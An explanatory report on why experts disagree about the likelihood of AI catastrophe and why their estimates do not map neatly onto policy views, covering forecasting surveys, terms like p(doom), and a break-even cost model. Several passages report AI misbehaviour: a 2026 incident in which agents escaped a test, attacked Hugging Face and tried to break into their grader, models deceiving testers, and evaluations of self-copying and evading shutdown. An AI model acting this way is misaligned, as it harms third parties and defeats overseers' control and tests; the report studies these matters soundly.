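# Disagreement about the size of AI risk and disagreement about what to do about it

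## The two questions experts are asked about AI catastrophe

Scientists and executives who work on artificial intelligence disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, how likely one is, and how soon it could happen. They also disagree about whether governments should restrict the publication of powerful models, require official approval before companies build or release them, or pause the training of more capable ones. Two recent episodes are evidence that a person's forecast doesn't reliably predict which policies they favor, although listeners tend to expect anyone with a high estimate of the danger to want a halt and anyone with a low one to oppose regulation.

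In April 2025 two groups published widely read but very different accounts of where AI was heading. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others. It forecast that progress would accelerate sharply once AI systems could do AI research by themselves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet, which changed most of economic life, but gradually.

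In November 2025 members of both camps signed a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Their forecasts remain far apart. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it anytime soon, and think people will outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least another 50 years. All of them nevertheless endorsed the same list of policies, including compulsory disclosure and independent audits. The essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where three of the signatories spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none, though they still disagree "wildly" about the long run.

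The other episode took place on 18 November 2026 at the DealBook Summit, a *New York Times* conference in New York. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called there for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, the long computations that produce new models. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and he would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing such a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". How much surveillance it would take depends on chips, data centres and inspectors, not on how dangerous AI is. Estimates of the danger matter when deciding whether a pause is worth that much surveillance.

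### A forecast and a choice

The forecasting question covers how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how soon it could come. In this field, a timeline is a person's estimate of when AI of a stated ability will exist. It does not by itself show how dangerous that AI would be. People can also agree on a remedy without sharing a timeline. The median timelines of the three *AI 2027* authors spanned five years in late 2025, but a year later Lifland still set out a single plan in the group's name.

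The question of choice is what should be done, who should do it and what is worth giving up for it. Even people who want the same thing disagree about who should do it. In September, Huamani (2026) collected the positions of AI executives for the Associated Press in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wants governments to help coordinate a slower pace. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, also backs a slowdown but doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge whether a model is fit for release. He would give competitors a week or two to examine it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called Amodei's direction correct, has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority and probably paid for by the industry. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects coordination and would let each company set its own pace.

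The parties also see different downsides to reducing AI risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI concedes that safety work has "significant costs" in speed but thinks it is well worth them. Hodak cites a loss of liberty. Others point to delayed cures, a smaller lead over China, or a market closed to newcomers.

The two questions overlap in one respect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that many people wrongly picture building AI as a roll of dice with some fixed probability of disaster. For example, whether anyone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train and inspect it. If he is right, a risk estimate includes an unstated assumption about policy. Two people may give different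 numbers because one of them expects governments to act, and a reader who takes the lower number as a reason for governments not to act has misread it. The full title of Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real* (2026) adds the question of whether regulatory action can prevent the threat, but answering yes to both questions would not settle what that action would cost.

### What the terms cover

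Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction. Writers usually distinguish two routes to it. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do harm, such as planning an attack with a pathogen. In loss of control, the system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and they cannot stop it. P(doom) is an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster.

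Some people use the word "catastrophic" less strictly. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reported in July 2026 on an MIT survey of 272 experts that defined it as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "civilization-scale" harm. Amodei has warned that rogue agents might soon seize much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would meet the survey's threshold even if nobody died. A probability of catastrophe is therefore of little use unless its author says which harms it includes.

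A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The boundary of the category is disputed because new rules would bind the companies inside it. Amodei says the rules he supports would fall only, or disproportionately, on frontier companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, replies that a draft from Anthropic's lobbyists would cover models trained with a hundredth of the computation that today's frontier models need, and so would burden much smaller firms. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), a Hungarian survey of the debate in early December, reports both claims, but the figure of a hundredth is Sacks's own.

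Three remedies recur in the argument.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. Open-weight restrictions would ban publishing the weights of models above some level of capability, or allow it only after tests. Opponents worry about strong models staying with a few owners. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, calls that concentration the biggest risk in the industry. Newcomer's *13 Videos from CVAI* reports his argument that many moderately capable models are safer, since no single company or person could then do outsized harm. His new company helps businesses run their own models, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

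A licensing rule requires a developer or a model to get official approval before training or release. The United States has so far preferred a weaker arrangement. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes President Trump's June 2026 executive order, which set up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models. Companies that take part let the government examine a model early.

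A pause is a halt to the training of more capable models, either for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions. A slowdown, which Amodei calls "pacing", is a weaker form. Neither would switch off existing services. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and people would go on using ChatGPT as they do today. A permanent ban goes further, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to impose one on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

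### The main figures

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, but they have since come to disagree about the danger of AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about it. In October 2025 he and Bengio signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement on its safety. Bengio is also working on a technical remedy called "scientist AI", a system that would make honest predictions without favouring any outcome and could serve as a guardrail around less trustworthy systems. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) summarises the Davos session where he presented it in January 2026.

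LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. In November 2026, the Washington State broadcaster TVW quoted him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will mediate what people read and hear. Anyone who holds that view has a reason to distrust rules that leave the strongest models with a handful of companies, and would still have that reason if they came to think a takeover was more likely.

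Narayanan and Kapoor stand by their thesis and announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they are expanding it into a book for 2027. They concede that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Amodei, who fears this process, says that a partial version has begun across the industry but that the full version, with no human involvement or understanding, does not yet exist.

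Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now wants governments to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. If China proves determined to race regardless, the group would want development to resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. Lifland (2026) sets out this position in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply to Amodei, who shares his fear of losing control of AI. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first, and wants a slower pace and binding law instead. They disagree largely because they have different views of how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, more than the American lead over China can provide,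 and that the two countries must therefore reach an agreement.

At DealBook, Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years and "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. This suggests that someone can move from supporting modest rules to supporting an indefinite pause because the modest rules failed to pass, without changing their view of the danger.

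### Why the questions became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still took it as a warning, because the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. He believes that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could do catastrophic damage. This extrapolation relies on his other observation, that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer because AI now helps to build it. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, urges caution about a different body of evidence, saying that in some of the most striking cases of models deceiving their testers, the testers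 had strongly provoked the behaviour.

OpenAI then paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported. It also adopted a trial rule of waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to research the capabilities of the next one.

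Calls for restraint came from inside the industry too. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for tools to "buy time", and Amodei's first essay followed on 12 September. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun attributed the public response to a collision of two movements, in which people already angry about data centres began to take the safety researchers seriously. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, the White House had a voluntary accord with the leading companies, but Congress had still not passed a new federal law.

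### Four combinations of estimate and remedy

The positions described so far can be sorted by whether a person thinks the risk of catastrophe is high or low, and by whether that person supports or opposes a specific restriction. The restriction has to be specific because almost nobody supports or opposes all of them. Amodei opposes a pause but supports laws that would let a regulator block a model. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security firm Gladstone AI, are a similar case. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they expect an AI incident that kills people. Yet Jeremie Harris calls a US–China treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it, and says the technology to verify Chinese compliance is not ready. Both brothers want enforcement tools prepared for an emergency deal.

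Narayanan and Kapoor belong in the low-estimate group because they forecast gradual change, not because they state a probability. Others also support a limit for reasons other than an imminent disaster. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues for slower development because companies have barely begun to use the AI they already own. Generative AI accounted for only 5.7 per cent of working hours in the United States by August 2025. This argument doesn't depend on any estimate of catastrophe. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) supports pacing from the view that AI should advance quickly, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

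Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, held the remaining position in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), he dismissed doomsday scenarios as unfounded and said market forces made new laws unnecessary. Like Amodei, he had an obvious commercial interest in his answer.

| Estimate of catastrophic risk | Supports a restriction | Opposes a restriction |
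|---|---|---|
| High | Dan Hendrycks: wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs | Dario Amodei: rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he wants a slower pace and binding law |
| Low | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: want compulsory transparency for frontier developers and no autonomous AI control of critical systems | Jensen Huang: wants no new laws or regulations |

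## What experts disagree about when they estimate the risk

A p(doom) combines at least four judgments into one number: whether strong AGI will exist by a given date, whether people will then lose control of it or use it to attempt mass killing, whether governments and developers will contain the damage, and how bad things will get if they fail. Experts disagree about each of these separately, and you can't tell from the number alone which of them a person is pessimistic about.

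The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk in steps, which Hadshar lists in a comparison of published estimates for the Forecasting Research Institute. Carlsmith saw a 65 per cent chance that by 2070 people could affordably build AI systems that can plan and act strategically. Given that, he saw an 80 per cent chance of strong incentives to build and deploy them. He put 40 per cent on safe versions being much harder to build than versions that seek power in unintended ways but still look worth deploying, and 65 per cent on some of those systems then doing harm on the order of a trillion dollars. Multiplied together, the four figures give about 14 per cent. He put the chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction at 5 per cent, so he expected most trillion-dollar failures to stop short of it.

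Two people can arrive at the same p(doom) while disagreeing about the probability of every step leading to it. The table gives invented figures for two researchers. Each percentage assumes that the events in the rows above it have happened.

| Judgment | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI exists by 2100 | 90% | 30% |
| People lose control of it or use it to attempt mass killing | 40% | 25% |
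| Governments and developers fail to contain the damage | 25% | 80% |
| The result is extinction or a comparable disaster | 60% | 90% |
| P(doom), the product of the four | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Researcher A thinks strong AGI is close to certain and hard to keep safe, but trusts society to catch most failures. Researcher B doubts that it will arrive this century and thinks it would usually behave safely, but has little confidence that anyone could cope if it didn't. The same news would therefore change their estimates by different amounts. If strong AGI arrived next year, A's p(doom) would rise from 5.4 to 6 per cent, while B's would rise to 18 per cent. If both became convinced that governments and developers would do nothing, A's would rise to about 22 per cent and B's to only about 7 per cent.

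### How far apart the estimates are

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were specialists in those threats. Others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. They made forecasts, argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers over four stages, and the institute gave prizes for good arguments. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the institute used "reciprocal scoring": participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and did better the closer they came. These were the medians for AI:

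| Harm caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', though only about 30 AI experts answered. The superforecasters still thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but they thought nuclear war was more likely to kill a tenth of humanity.

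Within both groups, the people who best predicted everyone else's answers gave lower estimates of the danger. The top fifth of AI experts on that measure, a group of five people, gave a median estimate of 0.24 per cent for extinction by 2100, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole. Superforecasters also scored higher than experts, but only because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar points out that they are a small circle who have spent a lot of time comparing forecasts. Nobody knows yet whether people who are better at predicting others' answers also make more accurate forecasts about 2100.

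In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on the study. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent during the study, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

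This gap is much wider than the tournament's, partly because the institute deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly. It found the worried ones through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has long treated AI as a leading danger.

### When AI arrives, and how dangerous it is

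Disagreement about timelines is separate from disagreement about risk. In an interview about the collaboration, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that the sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group gave 88 per cent. The odds were nearly the same even though the groups' estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Karger allowed that they might have been imagining different things, since a system could meet that description and still be only modestly better than people.

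After the tournament the institute also asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. It defined this as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the economy as much as that would. Most of the disagreement between the two groups remained, so their dispute was not only about when the technology would arrive. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. The ratio between the medians fell from about nine to six, while the gap in percentage points grew.

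The institute's current evidence on timelines comes from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers, economists and strong forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters' median date was 2047. The experts' answers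 imply very roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of the 80 per cent.

Among the same people, 57.5 per cent of the experts and 69.8 per cent of the superforecasters expected AI's overall effect in the United States over the next 20 years to be good.

Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, puts strong AGI in the early to middle 2030s, far earlier than the panel does. Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton, put it decades away. The two sides also disagree about how AI will be adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Their example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes them at length and replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. It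 cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having bought anything.

They also disagree about whether there is a limit to how fast AI can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor write that self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety restricted how quickly companies could put them on the road and collect data. Kokotajlo's group answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how much data current systems need, and that need could fall. The teenager example is good evidence that learning to drive doesn't have to take two decades, but it is weaker evidence about drug trials, where even the cleverest researchers have to wait for patients' bodies to respond.

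Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most with Kokotajlo's group about where the harm will start. Narayanan and Kapoor think that both benefits and risks come mainly from putting AI to use, so the speed of research matters little to them. Kokotajlo's group thinks AI will start repeatedly improving itself within two to ten years, inside companies that adopt their own newest models immediately. Both sides expect AI's part in AI research to grow gradually, but Kokotajlo's group argues that a gradual curve can still be very steep.

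### Control, severity and society's response

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academic researchers, how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

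Respondents' views differed by occupation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers gave an average of 1.29 to the claim that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, while academics gave it 2.93. Safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, while respondents in industry gave it 3.57. Still, 77 per cent of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

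An expert who sees AI as a tool can still worry about misuse, since a tool can be a weapon. One of Field's respondents dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity but thought the pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically. Experts who give a p(doom) rarely say how much of it comes from people misusing AI and how much from AI systems themselves.

Disagreement about severity is often about whether anything could kill everyone. Sceptical teams in the tournament argued that the logistics of doing so would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would gain little by attacking, and that humans would defend themselves. Their opponents pointed to engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and noted that an AI might need to succeed only once. The institute listed whether extinction is possible among the main sources of disagreement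 in the collaboration. The two groups agreed far more when the institute asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or severely depress human well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent.

One reader who commented on the institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, but otherwise held views close to the worried group's. If asked only about extinction, that reader would have seemed much less worried.

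The collaboration also includes an example of the policy assumption that Amodei finds hidden in risk estimates. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. They had become more hopeful about the response, although they had not changed their view of the technology.

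*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the MIT-led survey of 272 experts that defined catastrophe broadly, made this assumption explicit. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. In late 2025 the panel rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years in two scenarios. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the panel saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from each of 18 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. All 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

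The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for dangerous capabilities if nothing changed. The tournament's AI experts gave 0.35 per cent for 2030, but most of the difference probably comes from the threshold rather than from greater alarm. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is some 800 times the death toll that would count for Saeri and colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also report averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the tournament used medians. They warn that their numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10 per cent line.

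### Wording and the choice of people

Small changes to a question can greatly change the answer. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median was 2 per cent. It then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median became 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

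The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that estimates of existential risk are affected by anchoring, the habit of guessing close to whatever numbers are already in mind. Percentages bring to mind figures between 1 and 99, while odds bring to mind the tiny chances of winning a lottery. Titotal also describes how people can overestimate a risk by trying to be modest. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes may think it arrogant to be 99 per cent sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and so put the chance at 5 per cent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

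It is less clear how much this problem affects specialists. In a discussion below Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. Another reader replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still matter. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers, four versions of its extinction question produced similar medians in 2023, 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. This suggests that how a question describes the disaster makes little difference, but it doesn't test the effect of changing the form of the answer, as the experiment with graduates did.

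Forecast dates also depend on how a question is worded. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, notes that the AI Impacts survey's median date for human-level AI differed by 69 years depending on whether the question referred to "tasks" or "occupations". Connacher Murphy, who worked on the panel, replied that people can reasonably treat those as different things. Bouchard's main complaint was about a question in the panel's first wave that offered three scenarios for 2030. Even in the slowest, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and none described stagnation. Murphy answered that panellists chose the scenario that matched best, so the slow one also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought it had already come true.

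The institute accepted a second criticism from Bouchard, that it had asked experts what share of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030 but published the answers as probabilities. An expert certain that 30 per cent of the panel will choose "slow" and one barely persuaded of it would both answer 30. The original report gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance, which the institute corrected to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose it.

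The choice of respondents matters as much. In the tournament, 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that specialists willing to spend months debating the end of the world are unusually open to the idea that it might happen. Field's survey went to 1,090 people, and about a tenth replied. Most of the safety researchers who replied came through a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey.

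### Why discussion has not closed the gap

Field's explanation is that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Of those surveyed, 63 per cent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different aims would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

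These correlations are modest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated had a magnitude of 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When Field gave participants short texts to read, including one by the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell, their opinions hardly changed. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

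The adversarial collaboration is a better test of whether ignorance explains the gap, because its sceptics did the reading. They spent a median of 80 hours on the project, more than twice as long as the worried group, and each side could summarise the other's case well. Yet the sceptics' median estimate moved by only 0.02 percentage points. Some participants in the earlier tournament had blamed its slow comment threads for the lack of movement, but the collaboration used video calls as well and got much the same result. Unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain why informed people still disagree, though it may explain why many machine-learning researchers give the subject little thought.

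Different expectations about the next few years appear to explain little of the disagreement. The institute asked participants for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. The best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, which measures what AI models can do by themselves, would conclude that a leading model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent. The sceptics thought there was only about a 1 per cent chance that an evaluator would find this, so they didn't expect to learn much.

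The remaining difference is in their starting points, which lead each side to think the other carries the burden of proof. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they see sudden extinction as an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence. The worried group started from the observation that on most continents, many large mammals died out when humans arrived, so they think optimists have to explain why the arrival of something more intelligent would go well this time.

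Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared different ways of combining historical comparisons to get a starting probability for AI-caused extinction by 2070. The results ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, even though the evidence about AI was the same in each case.

The groups also disagreed about long chains of reasoning. The worried participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict anything. Titotal shares the doubt, because errors compound when people multiply guesses. These errors can make an estimate too low as well as too high. Titotal's own example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver reached that number by giving Trump a 50 per cent chance of surviving each of several stages. The forecast was far too low,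 probably because Silver overlooked that a candidate who survives the early stages is more likely to survive the later ones. Someone who splits AI risk into steps and treats them as independent could underestimate it in the same way.

The tournament offers some support for the idea that general outlook matters, because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so when their forecasts could not be proved wrong for decades. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near term, and overestimated how worried other people were. This pattern fits their explanation, but it would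 also fit someone who sincerely thinks the danger begins only once AI far surpasses people.

### How far the events of 2026 have narrowed it

Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate in the first results from the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely and specialists 8.6 per cent. Over all 38 questions, individuals' accuracy was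 unrelated to how high they put the long-run risks, so a good record on the near future doesn't yet show whose p(doom) to believe.

By spring 2026 the two groups had moved closer on the pace and importance of AI. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. From summer 2025 to spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. On some questions the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. Both groups expected that at the end of 2026 the longest task AI could complete at that success rate would be one that takes a person about three and a half hours. METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at just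 over three hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

None of those questions were about extinction or loss of control. The panel's answers and those Saeri and colleagues collected also predate the Hugging Face attack in July. Experts in Field's two clusters could interpret that attack in opposite ways. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent would expect the swarm to choose its own targets, while those who see AI as a tool could be reassured by how little damage the attack did.

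The attack doesn't settle the question the collaboration identified as its best test either, because breaking into a company is different from copying oneself, gathering resources and surviving attempts at shutdown. One reader of the institute's summary pointed out that even a positive finding might be disputed, since the criterion about avoiding deactivation could mean spreading copies across commercial cloud providers or something much harder, such as infiltrating secure private computing centres. The sceptics, who put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.1 per cent against the worried group's 20 per cent, said they would raise their estimate to 1 per cent if evaluators reported these abilities before 2030.

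## When a risk estimate decides a policy and when it does not

A sceptic whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent may still have no reason to change their mind about a policy, depending on what it costs and how much good it would do. A cheap measure can already be worth having at 0.1 per cent, while an expensive one may still not be worth having at 1 per cent.

### The break-even probability

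A simple model makes the comparison exact. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if governments do not adopt a measure, r the share of that probability the measure would remove, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth having if

p × r × L > C

On average, the measure prevents a loss of p × r × L. This equals C when p is C / (r × L), the break-even probability. People who agree on r, L and C should favour the measure if their p is above that number and oppose it if their p is below.

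These figures are invented. A catastrophe costs 10,000 units. Requiring frontier developers to report dangerous incidents costs 0.1 units and removes 2 per cent of the risk. A pause costs 50 units and removes 30 per cent of the risk. The last row assumes that a pause instead raises the risk by a tenth, for example by letting less careful developers take the lead.

| Measure | r | C | Break-even probability | Net gain if p is 10% | Net gain if p is 0.1% |
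|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | 2% | 0.1 | 0.05% | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| Pause | 30% | 50 | about 1.7% | 250 | −47 |
| Pause that backfires | −10% | 50 | none | −150 | −51 |

An expert who puts p at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 0.1 per cent both accept the reporting rule. Their estimates differ a hundredfold, but both are above 0.05 per cent.

They disagree about the pause because their estimates of p differ. At the sceptic's 0.1 per cent, even a pause that removed the whole risk would be worth only 10 units, short of the 50 needed to justify it. Evidence that pauses work well would therefore not persuade the sceptic, who would have to raise p above 1 per cent to support one.

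A third expert also puts p at 10 per cent but rejects the pause because they expect it to backfire. Persuading this expert that AI is more dangerous would only strengthen the objection, because the harm they expect from the pause grows with the risk. The sceptic would also vote against the pause, but only the sceptic's vote depends on p.

### Thresholds from published models

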